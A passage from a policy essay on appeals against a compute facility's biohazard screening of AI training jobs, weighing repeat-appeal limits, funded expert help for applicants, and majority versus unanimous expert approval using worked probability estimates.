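Compensation makes sense when the project can no longer happen, for instance because the grant has ended. Paying ten such applicants a fixed $20,000 each would cost $200,000, much less than the reviews. The money should not come from the screening staff's budget, or they might approve doubtful jobs to avoid paying. The facility wouldn't have to admit a mistake. In its plan for the Cambodian borrowers, the IFC offered restructured loans and a local facilitator without conceding a breach of policy.

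### Trying again

Some limit on repeat appeals is necessary, because a dangerous applicant needs to win only once. If each appeal has an independent 5% chance of wrongly succeeding, the applicant has a 23% chance of winning at least once in five attempts and a 40% chance in ten. The applicant may also learn something about the screen from each attempt.

The existing bodies mostly require something new before they consider a case again. The Inspection Panel rejects a repeat complaint unless it presents evidence or circumstances that nobody knew about the first time. The Sanctions Board can reconsider a decision in rare cases, such as a clerical error or decisive new evidence. A facility could adopt a similar rule and allow one appeal for each version of a workload.

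Deciding what counts as a new version is difficult. A protein model trained without toxin sequences is a different job, and the researcher should be able to submit it the next day. But an applicant could remove one file at a time to find out which one the staff object to. The facility could accept one substantial revision immediately and make the applicant wait six months before a third attempt, unless new evidence appeared. The same experts should see the earlier applications, since a series of small changes may look innocent if they read only the latest one.

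If a reviewer finds that two of three objections are wrong but upholds the refusal because of the third, the next reviewer should not start with all three. The UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) recommends updating the published reasons for a listing after each unsuccessful petition and attaching earlier reports to the new one. Permanent members of the sanctions committee can currently read those earlier reports, but other states involved in a case may not be able to. A facility should give every reviewer the whole history and remove disproved objections from the reasons for refusal.

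### Help with the appeal

An appeal that depends on expert argument will favour applicants who can afford experts. Existing bodies make it fairly easy to start a case. The Inspection Panel accepts complaints in the complainants' own language, requires no special form, and lets them use representatives and advisers. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson has been recruiting lawyers to work for petitioners without charge, and planned an online workshop to train them. The Office finds that a lawyer helps petitioners explain their reasons clearly and avoid contradicting themselves.

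A small university that is refused compute would probably need a biologist more than a lawyer. The facility should pay for the cleared expert in every hazard review, and for the special advocate when a case involves secret intelligence, so the $40,000 above includes both. Some applicants would also need help before the review, when they have two weeks to answer a technical notice. If a third of the 67 needed $5,000 each, this help would cost about $110,000, or roughly 5% of the $2.1 million for rechecks and reviews. An independent body should choose the advisers, because applicants may not trust a biologist who hopes to work for the screening staff later.

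Help would also improve the evidence that the reviewer sees. A project can look dangerous because the applicant has not described its precautions, and the reviewer may never learn of them. Free help would encourage some hopeless appeals, but the recheck should screen out most of them with little work.

### Running a job while experts disagree

The most serious objection to the procedure is that no run should start while any competent person still thinks it hazardous. A researcher with a sound project loses another year by waiting, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it gets out. On this view, the researcher should not have started on 3 May, because the facility's staff still thought the toxin sequences might be enough.

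Part of the objection is easy to accept. Under the procedure, no disputed job starts until the review finishes, and a modified run starts only if staff agree that the modification removes the hazard. But some staff may never change their minds. If continued disagreement were enough to stop a run, the review would be pointless, because the people who refused the job could block it by continuing to object.

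A narrower version is more convincing. The charter could require all the cleared experts on a hazard case, not just a majority, to agree before the run starts. Suppose three experts examine each case, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A majority rule would approve about 97% of sound jobs and 2.8% of dangerous ones, while a unanimity rule would approve about 73% and 0.1%.

Majority voting on the 49 wrong refusals and 18 right ones would admit about 12 more sound projects than unanimity, and an average of 0.49 more dangerous ones. A majority rule is therefore better only if the expected harm from a dangerous project is less than the harm from about 25 wrong refusals. If a dangerous project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $10 billion disaster, its expected harm equals that of ten wrong refusals, so a majority should be enough. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, its expected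 harm equals that of 100 wrong refusals, so the experts should have to agree unanimously. Real experts often make the same mistakes because they have read the same papers, so both rules would be less reliable than these figures suggest.

The facility could choose the voting rule according to the worst plausible outcome, and ask experts with no stake in the case to judge that outcome before they know how the others will vote. For the protein researcher, much would depend on whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Because a pathogen, unlike a toxin, can spread from person to person, it would be reasonable to let one informed doubter stop a run that might help somebody design one.
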